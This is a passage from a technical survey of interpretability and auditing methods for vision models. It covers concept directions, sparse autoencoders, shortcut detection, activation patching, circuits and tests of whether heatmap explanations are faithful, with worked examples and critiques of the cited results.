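After finding a polysemantic channel, Hesse and colleagues replace it with one channel for each of two concepts and a third that corrects for what those two channels share. The network's output stays the same. On average, each concept's new channel had 114% or 125% of the original activation on its own concept and a slightly negative activation on the other. The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time.

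*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. The method collects the image patches that activate a unit most and, for each patch, computes the contribution of every unit in the previous layer (its activation times its weight). It clusters the patches by these contributions, without fixing the number of clusters in advance, and creates one subunit per cluster. If an earlier unit contributes mainly to one cluster, its weight goes to that cluster's subunit. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally.

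Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 2 and 1 on three earlier units. A clock gives those units activations of 3, 0 and 1, which contribute 6, 0 and 1 to the unit's total. A cauliflower gives them activations of 0, 3 and 1, which contribute 0, 6 and 1, so the total is 7 for both. DUNE splits the unit into a clock subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5 and a cauliflower subunit with weights of 0, 2 and 0.5. For a clock, the subunits produce 6.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 7.

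When the units in DINOv2 were split, the similarity score for the images that activate each unit most rose from 36.2 to 64.85. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%, but any division of the weights, even a random one, would preserve it, so only the similarity scores and related measures are evidence that the subunits are meaningful. A measure of how well a single-concept label predicts a unit's activation across all images also rose, from 10.5 to 34.1, so the improvement was not limited to the strongest activations.

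The subunits also allow more precise edits. In a model that writes captions, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits linked to a named object, such as a cake. At several rates of successful removal, the captions kept more of the other objects than they did after edits to whole units. DUNE does not yet cover attention heads. Because it treats each unit separately, several subunits in a layer may also represent the same concept.

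### Training a concept direction

An auditor who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction in a layer's activations. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from 2018:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as a copyright tag, and random images for comparison.
2. Record the chosen layer's activations for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
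4. Take the vector *v* perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. This is the concept activation vector.

The sensitivity of class *c* to the concept is the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the logit *z*_c with respect to the activations *a*:

Sensitivity = ∇_a *z*_c · *v*

TCAV measures how fast a class's logit changes as the activations move slightly towards a concept. It reports the share of the class's images for which this rate is positive.

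A classifier's direction can be misleading because the classifier only has to tell the two sets apart. Suppose unit 1 responds to the tag and to brightness, while unit 2 responds to brightness alone. Their activations are *a*₁ = *t* + *e* and *a*₂ = *e*, where *t* is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if not, and *e* is brightness. Subtracting *a*₂ from *a*₁ gives *t*, so the classifier learns the direction (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. But adding a tag to a picture changes only *a*₁, so the tag's direction is (1, 0).

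If a class depends only on brightness, through unit 2, its gradient is (0, 1). The classifier's direction gives a sensitivity of −0.71, which wrongly suggests that the tag lowers the class's score. The tag's own direction gives the correct value of zero.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) avoids this by predicting the activations from the concept label, instead of the label from the activations. Each entry of the vector comes from a separate regression:

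*v* = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*)

In the example, brightness is unrelated to the tag, so the covariance between *a*₂ and the label is zero and the result is (1, 0). For yes/no labels, the formula reduces to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Noise unrelated to the concept averages out over enough images, whereas a classifier may give weight to a noisy unit because that unit helps cancel noise in another.

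The covariance version cannot fix a poor choice of images. If every picture with a tag also shows a horse, the difference between the averages includes the horse. Using the same pictures with and without the tag avoids this.

### Sets of concepts that keep or change an answer

Testing one concept at a time misses cues that can substitute for each other, as occlusion did when the mane and the tag were each enough to recognise a horse. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set that keeps the model's answer unchanged when the method erases all other concepts from the activations. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no concept can be left out without losing that effect.

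In the horse example, {mane} and {tag} are both abductive explanations, and {mane, tag} is the only contrastive one. Every contrastive explanation contains at least one concept from each abductive explanation, because any abductive explanation left intact would be enough to preserve the answer. One of the algorithms uses this relationship to avoid trying every combination of concepts.

Canizales and colleagues obtain the concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and fit a linear map between CLIP's vectors and those of the model under audit, so the user has to supply only a list of words, not labelled concept images. In their examples, the concept "harbour" was sufficient for the model to classify some pictures as ships, and "forest" was sufficient for it to classify some as deer, both of which an auditor would want to investigate.

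Without a further assumption, proving that one concept on a list of 20 is sufficient means testing all 524,288 combinations of the other 19. The method assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original answer, so it only has to test the case in which all 19 are missing. Canizales and colleagues present evidence for this assumption, but it could fail for a concept that counts against the answer.

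The explanations also depend on the list of concepts. If "antlers" is not on it, erasing every listed concept except "forest" may leave information about antlers in the activations. The forest would then look sufficient for the prediction even though the model was also using the animal.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a list of concepts. It is a small network that learns to reproduce another model's activations *x* from a longer list of numbers *z*, most of which should be zero:

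*z* = max(0, *W*_e *x* + *b*_e)

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ_i |*z*_i|

Each column of *W*_d is a direction, which researchers call a feature when taken together with its activation *z*_i. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large activations. A common variant drops the second term and instead keeps only the *k* largest activations.

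The penalty favours features that match patterns in the data. Suppose *x* is (3, 4) and every feature direction has length 1. Two features along the axes can reproduce *x* with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7*λ*. One feature along (0.6, 0.8) can reproduce it with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5*λ*. If that combination of activations occurs often, training should favour a single feature for it.

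In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features match broader categories of ImageNet classes. For each feature, they found the smallest category in a standard word hierarchy that contained every class the feature was active on, then measured what share of that category's classes activated it. In DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 features, fewer than one in a thousand, were active on more than 99% of the classes in their category. Some of these matched whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Among an equal number of random directions, 6 met this standard, and none of the model's original units did.

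With DINOv2, training classifiers on the features raised accuracy on sketches from 62.2% to 63.4% but lowered it on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions from 75.2% to 66.3%. With a ResNet, it lowered accuracy on all five test sets.

Bağcı and colleagues compared several autoencoders with their own method on DINOv2. These are some of their results, with coherence again measuring the similarity of the images that activate a unit or feature most:

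| Representation | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% |

The basic and JumpReLU autoencoders had less coherent features than the original units, so training a sparse autoencoder does not always make features easier to interpret.

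### Whether the features are stable

An autoencoder retrained from different random starting weights learns different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether the differences matter. Li matched the features of two autoencoders one to one by the similarity of their directions, then removed each feature of a pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

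The test covered two layers of DINOv2 and one of SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or used an autoencoder with random directions, so the matches are meaningful even though many failed.

Similar directions are not enough because two features can be active on different parts of an image. Li's cheaper test, which needs only the layer under study, shows why. Let *c* be the cosine similarity of the two directions, *ρ* the cosine similarity of their activations over many patches, and *r* the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The relative error from replacing one feature with the other is:

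Error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

With *r* = 1, *c* = 0.95 and *ρ* = 0.8, the error is 0.48, above the limit of 0.25, even though the directions are nearly the same. On the first set of test images, predictions from this formula about which pairs would pass were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting.

DUNE's subunits matched with an average similarity of 92% across three runs, compared with 87% for the most stable autoencoder tested. However, DUNE has no random starting weights, which makes its results easier to repeat. With either method, an auditor who finds a suspicious feature should check whether it reappears in another run before relying on it.

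### Suppressing a feature in an aircraft classifier

A stable, recognisable feature may still have little effect on the network's answer. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma then trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's last feature maps and chose eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings.

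For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most and blurred the surrounding region, up to 9 of the 49 cells in the feature map. This changed the predicted family in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% when blurring a random region of the same size. Suppressing the feature throughout the image without blurring changed none of the 400 predictions. It lowered the logit of the correct family by 0.098 on average, whereas blurring lowered it by 4.5.

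This is probably because the blurred region contained much more than the one feature. A patch with landing gear also shows part of the engine and fuselage, and several features may represent the gear itself. One feature was active mainly on landing gear, and the 50 patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s. Yet even blurring the region around the gear changed only 4% of predictions, so the classifier had other evidence for a 737.

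The study covers one model, one autoencoder and eight hand-picked features, so it cannot show how often single features matter. For audits, it suggests that a model may still rely on a cue even if suppressing one feature that seems to represent that cue has only a small effect.

### Ranking units and concepts by suspicion

A layer can have thousands of units or features, too many to inspect this way. If the cue is known and has a location, the auditor can rank units by how much they focus on it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, define a neuron spurious score for this. They compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for one unit, keep only its strongest area, and measure what share of that area lies on the cue. The score is the average share over a sample of images. If 7 of the area's 10 cells lie on a coloured sticker, that image contributes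 0.7.

Computing the score requires no counterexamples, but someone must outline the cue in each image. Le and colleagues used skin photographs in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Some units responded almost entirely to the patch, others almost entirely to the lesion, and many to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Disconnecting the units with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with an inserted patch from 37% to only 40%. The gain was probably small largely because the mixed units still carried information about the patch.

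In vision transformers, Le and colleagues had more trouble finding a clear set of units that encoded only the cue. The score is also hard to interpret for large cues. If the background fills 80% of a bird photograph, a unit that activates at random places will score about 0.8.

When nobody has named the cue, the model's mistakes can help to find it. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, first break down the activations of image patches into a small set of concepts. They use non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation as a sum of concepts with no subtraction. For each misclassified image, they then shift the activations a step in the direction that reduces the loss:

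*a*′ = *a* − *d* · ∇_a Loss

Here *d* is the size of the step. The method records which concepts switch on or off. When the model has missed a waterbird, the bird's own features should already be active, so the step is more likely to add the water concept. When the model has mistaken a landbird for a waterbird, the step should remove the water concept. A concept's score for a class is the average of two rates: how often the step adds the concept to missed members of the class, and how often it removes the concept from images wrongly assigned to the class. Both rates are net of changes in the opposite direction. With rates of 70% and 60%, the score is 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 for a suspected shortcut.

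On Waterbirds, the high-scoring concepts were mostly backgrounds, such as bamboo or waves. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On the celebrity portraits, suppressing the high-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Suppressing random concepts there gave 45.4%, but that result varied so much between runs that the comparison is less convincing.

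The method requires class labels and enough misclassified images, so it depends on counterexamples, as slice discovery does, although nobody has to label them as such. It also works less well for cues that are spread over the image. In the portraits, where the known shortcut was gender, no concept correlated strongly with gender, and one of the main suspected concepts seemed to be the shape and length of hair.

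### Reading shortcuts from the weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEE, a method that needs neither a named cue nor examples of the model's mistakes. BEE adds a linear classifier to a pretrained model such as CLIP and sets each class's starting weights to CLIP's vector for the class name. During training, the weights for "fire truck" move towards whatever helps the classifier recognise fire trucks in the training pictures, and this may include the presence of firefighters.

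To find these additions, BEE writes captions for the training images and extracts phrases from them. A language model and a dictionary of word relations remove phrases that name a class or something closely related to it. BEE scores each remaining phrase by comparing its vector *m* with the trained weights *w*_k of class *k*:

Score = *w*_k · *m* − min_j *w*_j · *m*

A phrase's score for a class is its similarity to that class minus its lowest similarity to any class, so a phrase equally similar to every class scores zero. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck" and its lowest similarity is 0.05, it scores 0.25. BEE keeps the phrases before the point where the ranked scores level off.

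This can work without counterexamples because the pretrained model supplies the missing information. Even if every training image of a fire truck also shows firefighters, CLIP has probably learned from other captioned images that the two are different, so its vectors for them differ.

Păduraru and colleagues tested the results on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, using 1,000 generated images per prompt. The model recognised the peafowl in every image for "a photo of a peafowl". For "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised the bird in only 5.3% of images and classified 93.4% as fire trucks. Adding people may have made the bird smaller or harder to see, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy, but not why nearly all the errors fell in the same class, unless the generator also drew fire trucks.

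The results from another pair of prompts are harder to interpret. The model recognised a Mexican hairless dog in 47.5% of the simple images, but in only 0.9% of those where the dog lay in the lap of a man reading a newspaper. It classified 36.6% of the second set as crosswords. Besides the newspaper, the second prompt added a man and a chair and changed the dog's position, and the model had already failed to recognise the dog in more than half of the simple images.

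The user has to supply the training images, the class names and a pretrained model that maps images and text into the same vector space. BEE can only find cues that the captions mention, so it would probably miss JPEG compression or a slight difference in staining. Its language model may also discard a real shortcut as too closely related to the class.

A high score does not prove that training created the link, since CLIP may have placed "firemen" near "fire truck" from the start. Subtracting the same score computed with the starting weights would show what training added. The score also compares only vectors and weights, so the auditor still has to test whether the model relies on the cue.

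## Testing whether the model uses what it represents

A cue that an auditor finds in a network's activations may have no effect on the network's answers. Auditors usually look for a suspected cue with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the cue from one layer's activations. Suppose the layer has one unit for cell shape and another for stain colour, and the cancer logit is 2 times the first plus 0 times the second. A probe could predict the stain colour perfectly, but recolouring the slide would not change the diagnosis.

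A probe can even succeed when the layer has no information about the cue itself. Colour matches diagnosis on 980 of the laboratory's 1,000 slides, so a probe could name the colour correctly on 98% of them from a layer that encodes only the diagnosis. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON Decomposition*, make this objection to existing audit methods, which test one concept at a time and so flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other. Testing the probe on slides where colour and diagnosis are unrelated would expose the mistake, because the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%.

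A model can also use a concept even when comparing average activations finds no direction for it. Suppose two units, *a*₁ and *a*₂, are both 1 or both −1 when a watermark is present, and one is 1 and the other −1 when it is absent, with all four patterns equally common. Each unit averages zero with or without the watermark, so comparing the averages gives no concept direction. The next layer can still compute |*a*₁ + *a*₂|, which is 2 with the watermark and 0 without it, and base the answer on that.

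There is some evidence that trained vision models behave this way. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 workshop paper by Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, searched a model trained with a shortcut for the visual patterns that carried it. The same patterns were also distinct and localised in a second model trained without the shortcut, so finding them in a model does not show that it learned the shortcut. Weakening the patterns did change how much the predictions relied on them. *Inference Dynamics*, a new preprint by Wang and Lu, cites Huang and Chang's 2025 study of transformers that count objects. In those transformers, information could be easy to read from a late layer but have no effect on the answer, or affect the answer before a linear probe could easily read it.

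### Changing the cue in the image

The most direct test of reliance is to change the cue in the image and see what happens to the answer. If the model predicts class *c* for image *x*, the effect of cue *q* is:

Δ_q = *z*_c(*x*) − *z*_c(*x* without *q*)

Removing a cue can have a large effect even if the predicted class stays the same. Wang and Lu treat a cue as relevant if removing it lowers the logit by at least 0.5. With two classes and the other logit unchanged, a drop of 0.5 would turn odds of 3 to 1 into about 1.8 to 1.

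A tester can also compare the model's accuracy on the object without the cue and on the cue without the object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) does this with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The models mostly used the object when the background or colour only weakly predicted the class in training, and depended more on the cue as that correlation grew stronger.

Deleting a cue and replacing it are different tests. If a forest replaces the lake behind a gull, the image loses evidence for "waterbird" and gains evidence for "landbird", so the logits may change more than they would with a neutral background, such as plain grey. But a neutral background risks the missingness bias seen with occlusion.

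A sham edit controls for the effect of editing itself, as the same-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9 do. The tester replaces the lake with another lake, using the same software and outline. If replacing the lake with forest lowers the waterbird logit by 3 and replacing it with another lake lowers it by 1, only about 2 of the 3 can be due to the change from water to land.

The edit must also leave the object unchanged. For images built from layers, Wang and Lu allowed an average change of at most 1 brightness level out of 255 outside the edited area. They also inspected 100 pairs from each editing procedure and revised the procedure if more than 5 had visible faults. Spawrious, the set of generated dog pictures, has no separate layers, so Wang and Lu required two segmentation models to agree on the dog's outline. They then used a detector to check that no animal remained in the new background.

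### Counterfactual explanations

These tests need someone to suggest a cue. A counterfactual explanation instead starts from the answer and searches for the smallest change to the image that would alter it:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) over images *x*′ that the model assigns to class *c*′

Here *d* measures the difference between the two images. Suppose the smallest change that switches the model's output from "cancerous" to "healthy" makes the whole slide pink and leaves the cells unchanged. A person can then see that the model relies on colour.

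Searching over individual pixels tends to produce faint noise that changes the model's answer but means nothing to a person. Many methods therefore search only among images that a generative model can produce. The results are easier to interpret, but they reflect the generator's correlations. If the generator was trained on photographs of gulls over water, it may alter the bird whenever it alters the background, and nobody can then tell which change affected the answer. *Inference Dynamics* cites a 2025 method by Sobieski and colleagues that confines the edit to a chosen region.

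The explanation also depends on how the method measures distance. Suppose a picture has water of strength *w* = 1 and a bird of strength *s* = 1, and the waterbird logit exceeds the landbird logit by 4*w* + 2*s* − 3, which is 3. If *d* is the straight-line distance, the smallest change that makes the two logits equal lowers *w* by 0.6 and *s* by 0.3. If *d* is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change lowers *w* by 0.75 and leaves *s* unchanged. Only the first explanation suggests that the bird matters, even though the model is the same.

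A counterfactual image shows one change that is enough to alter the answer, and there may be others. Generating several counterfactuals for each original image, with different starting points or distances, gives a better idea of what the model uses. Researchers also use counterfactual images as training data to correct models.

### Replacing activations between two runs

Editing an image can show that a cue matters, but not where in the network it takes effect. Activation patching can help find where. The tester runs the model on two matched images, replaces some of the activations in the first run with the corresponding ones from the second, and then computes the remaining layers. If the answer moves towards the second run's answer, the replaced activations account for some of the difference between the two answers.

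Wang and Lu use patching to find how deep in the network a cue can still be removed. They pair an image with a version that lacks the cue, and at each layer replace only the activations at the cue's original location. This location corresponds to positions in the feature maps of a convolutional network, or to the tokens for the patches the cue covers in a transformer. Each replacement starts from two unmodified runs, so effects do not accumulate across layers.

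They call the resulting score withdrawability:

*W* = (*z*_original − *z*_patched) / (*z*_original − *z*_removed)

Suppose the logit is 6 with the cue and 2 without it. If patching an early layer lowers the logit to 2.4, the score is (6 − 2.4) / (6 − 2) = 0.9, so the replacement reproduces 90% of the effect of removing the cue from the image. If patching a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, the score is 0.1.

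A second score, locality, is the size of the difference between the two runs at the cue's location divided by the total across all locations. If the cue covers the first two of four tokens and the differences are 3, 3, 1 and 1, locality is 6/8 = 0.75. If the information then spreads and the differences become 1, 1, 3 and 3, locality falls to 0.25.

Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In 86% to 93% of the image-cue pairs, depending on the model and dataset, withdrawability fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three of the tested layers. This lock-in, as they call it, typically began about 60% of the way through the network, though the depth varied widely between images.

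Lock-in means that other locations have absorbed information about the cue, not that the cue has become permanent. The tokens for a bird, for example, may now carry information about the lake behind it. If replacing the lake's tokens at a late layer has no effect, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the lake, because the test did not cover the other tokens that now carry that information.

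Several controls support the result. Sham edits and replacements at random locations did not produce the same pattern, while replacements next to the cue produced part of it. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in without eliminating it. Choosing backgrounds at random, instead of always from the opposite type, gave similar depths for the same images (rank correlation 0.79).

The preprint's second claim, that locality falls before withdrawability, is weaker. This order appeared in 80% to 89% of the pairs where both scores fell far enough to compare. But locality only had to fall to half its starting value, while withdrawability had to fall to 0.2. If both scores started at 1 and fell together, locality would still cross its threshold first.

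The transformer results are also partly built into the method, which never replaces the summary token. If the answer depends only on that token, replacing the image patches after the last layer cannot affect it, so withdrawability there must be zero. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 has no such token and locked in almost as often on Waterbirds (90.8% of pairs, against 93.1% for the transformer).

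### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu turn these measurements into a correction called Evidence Reset. It looks for a layer where the cue has begun to spread but patching its original location still works. For each training pair, the best layer is the one before lock-in with the highest value of (1 − *L*) · *W*, where *L* is locality. The earlier example might look like this:

| Layer | Patched logit | *W* | *L* | (1 − *L*) · *W* |
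|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Late | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The middle layer has the highest value. A small network learns to predict the best layer from the image and a mask of the cue, or to leave the image alone if no layer looks suitable. A second network learns to rebuild the activations at the cue's location from those around it, using the activations from the version without the cue as its target. The original classifier stays unchanged, and the method needs edited images only during training.

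The following results are averages over the two models. The residual is the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction for the edited image, divided by the original distance, so lower is better.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Residual | UrbanCars, worst group | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
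| Reset at the best fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |
| Reset at the measured best layer | 94.8% | 0.09 | 79.1% | 0.12 |

The comparison with the best fixed layer is the most informative, because both methods use the same training pairs and network for rebuilding activations. Choosing a layer for each image added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars. A network that learned to choose layers without the withdrawability and locality scores was only 0.2 points better than the fixed layer, averaged over both datasets, so the scores seem to help.

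Some of the reported figures are hard to explain. By definition, the residual should be about 1 for an uncorrected model and 0 when the cue has been removed from the image, but the table gives 0.89 and 0.36 for Waterbirds. A small constant in the formula might explain the 0.89, and the 0.36 could arise if the baseline used different edited images from the reference. The preprint also reports an average accuracy of 94.7% for standard training on UrbanCars. That average could not exceed 93.0% across eight equally sized groups, given 98.3% accuracy when both cues agree with the car and 47.7% in the worst group. The averages may give more weight to common combinations, although the preprint defines them as plain averages over the test images.

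The training pairs for Waterbirds raise another doubt, because the version "without" the cue has a background of the opposite type. If the model mistakes a waterbird in a forest for a landbird, the matching image shows the same bird on water, where relying on the background gives the right answer. Moving the prediction towards the one for that image could raise worst-group accuracy without making the model better at recognising birds.

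The larger practical obstacle is that Evidence Reset needs a mask of the cue for every image it corrects, even after training. In Waterbirds, the mask comes from the bird's outline, which an owner would not normally have. For a colour cast, the mask would cover the whole image, leaving no surrounding activations to rebuild from. The method is promising for cues with a known location, but other researchers still need to reproduce the results.

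### Circuits in vision transformers

Patching can also trace a cue's route through the network. In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP blocks, which are small networks, process each token separately. Each head and block adds its output to a running total for each token. Because these outputs are added, a tester can change what one component receives from another without changing what the rest receive. A circuit is a set of connections between components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour.

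Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for the circuit behind each ImageNet class:

1. Take 128 correctly classified images of the class, and make a copy of each with the object erased and the gap filled in.
2. Replace one connection's contribution with its value from the erased copy.
3. Keep the replacement if the class's logit hardly changes, and undo it otherwise.
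4. Repeat for the other connections. Those that still carry their original values form the circuit.

For a standard transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on images of the class. The strongest competing method needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. However, this test uses only images of that class, so a circuit that gave the same answer for every image would also pass. Żukowska and colleagues do report that combined circuits for different classes can tell the classes apart, which makes it less likely that the circuits give the same answer for every image.

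Circuits found for the same class from different samples of images overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, on the measure Network Dissection uses to match units with outlines. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with several routes able to do the same job. A connection's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

The circuits also leave out background shortcuts by design. The original image and its copy have the same background, so replacing a connection that carries only background information changes nothing, and the method discards that connection. To find the circuit for a background shortcut, an auditor would have to keep the object and change the background.

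CLIP can mistake an object for whatever is written on the picture. Żukowska and colleagues used a similar method to study this, comparing pictures with and without misleading words to find the connections that responded to the text. They then calculated the average difference that the text made to each component's output, and subtracted the part of the output that pointed in that direction. With large text, the share of pictures that CLIP labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on these pictures rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, which is good evidence that CLIP uses the connections they found to read the text.

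Random circuits are an important comparison for other tests too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features and measures how much of the class's logit a circuit preserves on its own:

Faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_empty) / (*m*_full − *m*_empty)

Here *m* is the logit minus the average over all classes. If it is 10 for the full model, 2 with every feature set to its typical value, and 9 with only the circuit's features left as they were, faithfulness is 7/8. In a standard transformer, the chosen features scored 94.1% and random ones 30.2%. The reverse test measures how much of the logit disappears when the circuit is removed from the full model. The chosen features scored 99.6%, but random ones scored 78.1%, so a large loss after removing a set of features is weak evidence that those features matter more than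 others.

### What an intervention can get wrong

An intervention can put the network into a state that no real image produces. Suppose two units, *a*₁ and *a*₂, are both 1 for water and both 0 for land. A later unit that computes max(0, *a*₁ − *a*₂) is then zero on every real image. If a tester takes an image of water and replaces only *a*₂ with its value for land, the later unit becomes 1 and may change the answer through a route that the model never normally uses.

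Taking activations from a real run is safer than setting them to zero or adding noise, but it does not remove this risk. After a few layers, the bird's tokens contain information about the lake, while the replaced background tokens come from a forest, a combination that no single photograph would produce. A false alarm is less likely if the result stays the same when the tester replaces both units or a wider area. The evidence for reliance is much stronger if the effect also appears when the tester edits the image itself.

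An intervention on one part of a network can also miss the model's reliance on it if another part carries the same information. Removing one part may not change the answer if the other is enough on its own, just as hiding either the mane or the tag did not when each was enough to identify the horse. A tester therefore has to remove the suspected parts together as well as separately before concluding that the model does not need them.

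Researchers may misinterpret even a large and repeatable effect. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes three language models that checked arithmetic, in which a small set of directions represented the answer the model was going to give, whether or not it was correct. The directions had seemed to represent whether the arithmetic was true, because changing the models' activations within them could turn wrong answers into right ones. But on new examples, a probe for the true answer did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's own answer was always right.

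The same confusion could easily arise in vision. If strengthening a supposed "water" direction raises the waterbird logit, the direction may represent water or just the answer "waterbird". An auditor can check this with images of water and land on which the model gives the same answer. If activations along the direction don't differ between the water and land images, the direction probably represents the answer.

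## Checking whether an explanation can be trusted

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. A heatmap that highlights the horse in a horse picture is plausible, but it is not faithful if the model relied on a copyright tag in the picture. Researchers have no correct heatmap of a real network to compare an explanation with, so they test for something that should be true if the explanation is faithful. Each test depends on an assumption, and a misleading explanation can pass when that assumption is false.

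### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2018. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the heatmap, and measures its similarity to the original. A variant retrains the network on shuffled labels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) summarise the result in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, writing that some heatmap methods can be insensitive to the weights or the labels.

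A method can fail this test because it mostly traces edges in the picture. An edge detector would draw a convincing outline of a horse without using the network. Methods that multiply by the input have a milder form of this problem, since the picture remains partly visible in the heatmap whatever the network's weights are.

Passing the test proves little, because a heatmap can highlight the wrong pixels and still change with the weights. The test is most useful for ruling methods out, though even a failure is not conclusive. A convolutional network with random weights still responds to edges, so a faithful heatmap of it might resemble one of the trained network.

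### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test removes parts of an image from most to least important according to the heatmap, and records the model's probability for the class after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the probability curve. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is better.

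Suppose a horse picture has five equal regions. The model relies mainly on the tag, less on the mane, a little on the body, and not at all on the grass or sky. Heatmap A ranks the regions in that order, and heatmap B ranks them in exactly the reverse order. These are invented probabilities for "horse":

| Regions removed | A, clean removal | B, clean removal | A, black fill | B, black fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
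| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve | 0.225 | 0.715 | 0.165 | 0.185 |

When a region is removed cleanly, the model computes its answer as if the region had never existed, and the test easily separates the two heatmaps. Filling the region with black produces an off-distribution image, because the training data contains no horse pictures with a fifth blacked out. The model's probability therefore drops sharply whichever region is removed first, and heatmap B scores almost as well as A even though it ranks the regions as wrongly as possible. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, call this data shift a critical issue for such tests.

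Poolpol and colleagues measured the effect on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They ran the deletion test with several replacements for the removed patches, and also with attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's computation. Some of the areas under the curve, where lower is better, were:

| Order of removal | Black fill | White fill | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
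|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers. With black fill, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely distinguished a heatmap from a random order. Attention masking separated them clearly.

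Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their figures support a narrower claim. The same two methods lead in every column, and the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The size of their lead over a random order changes most. The study also covers only one model, which was right on 57% of test scans.

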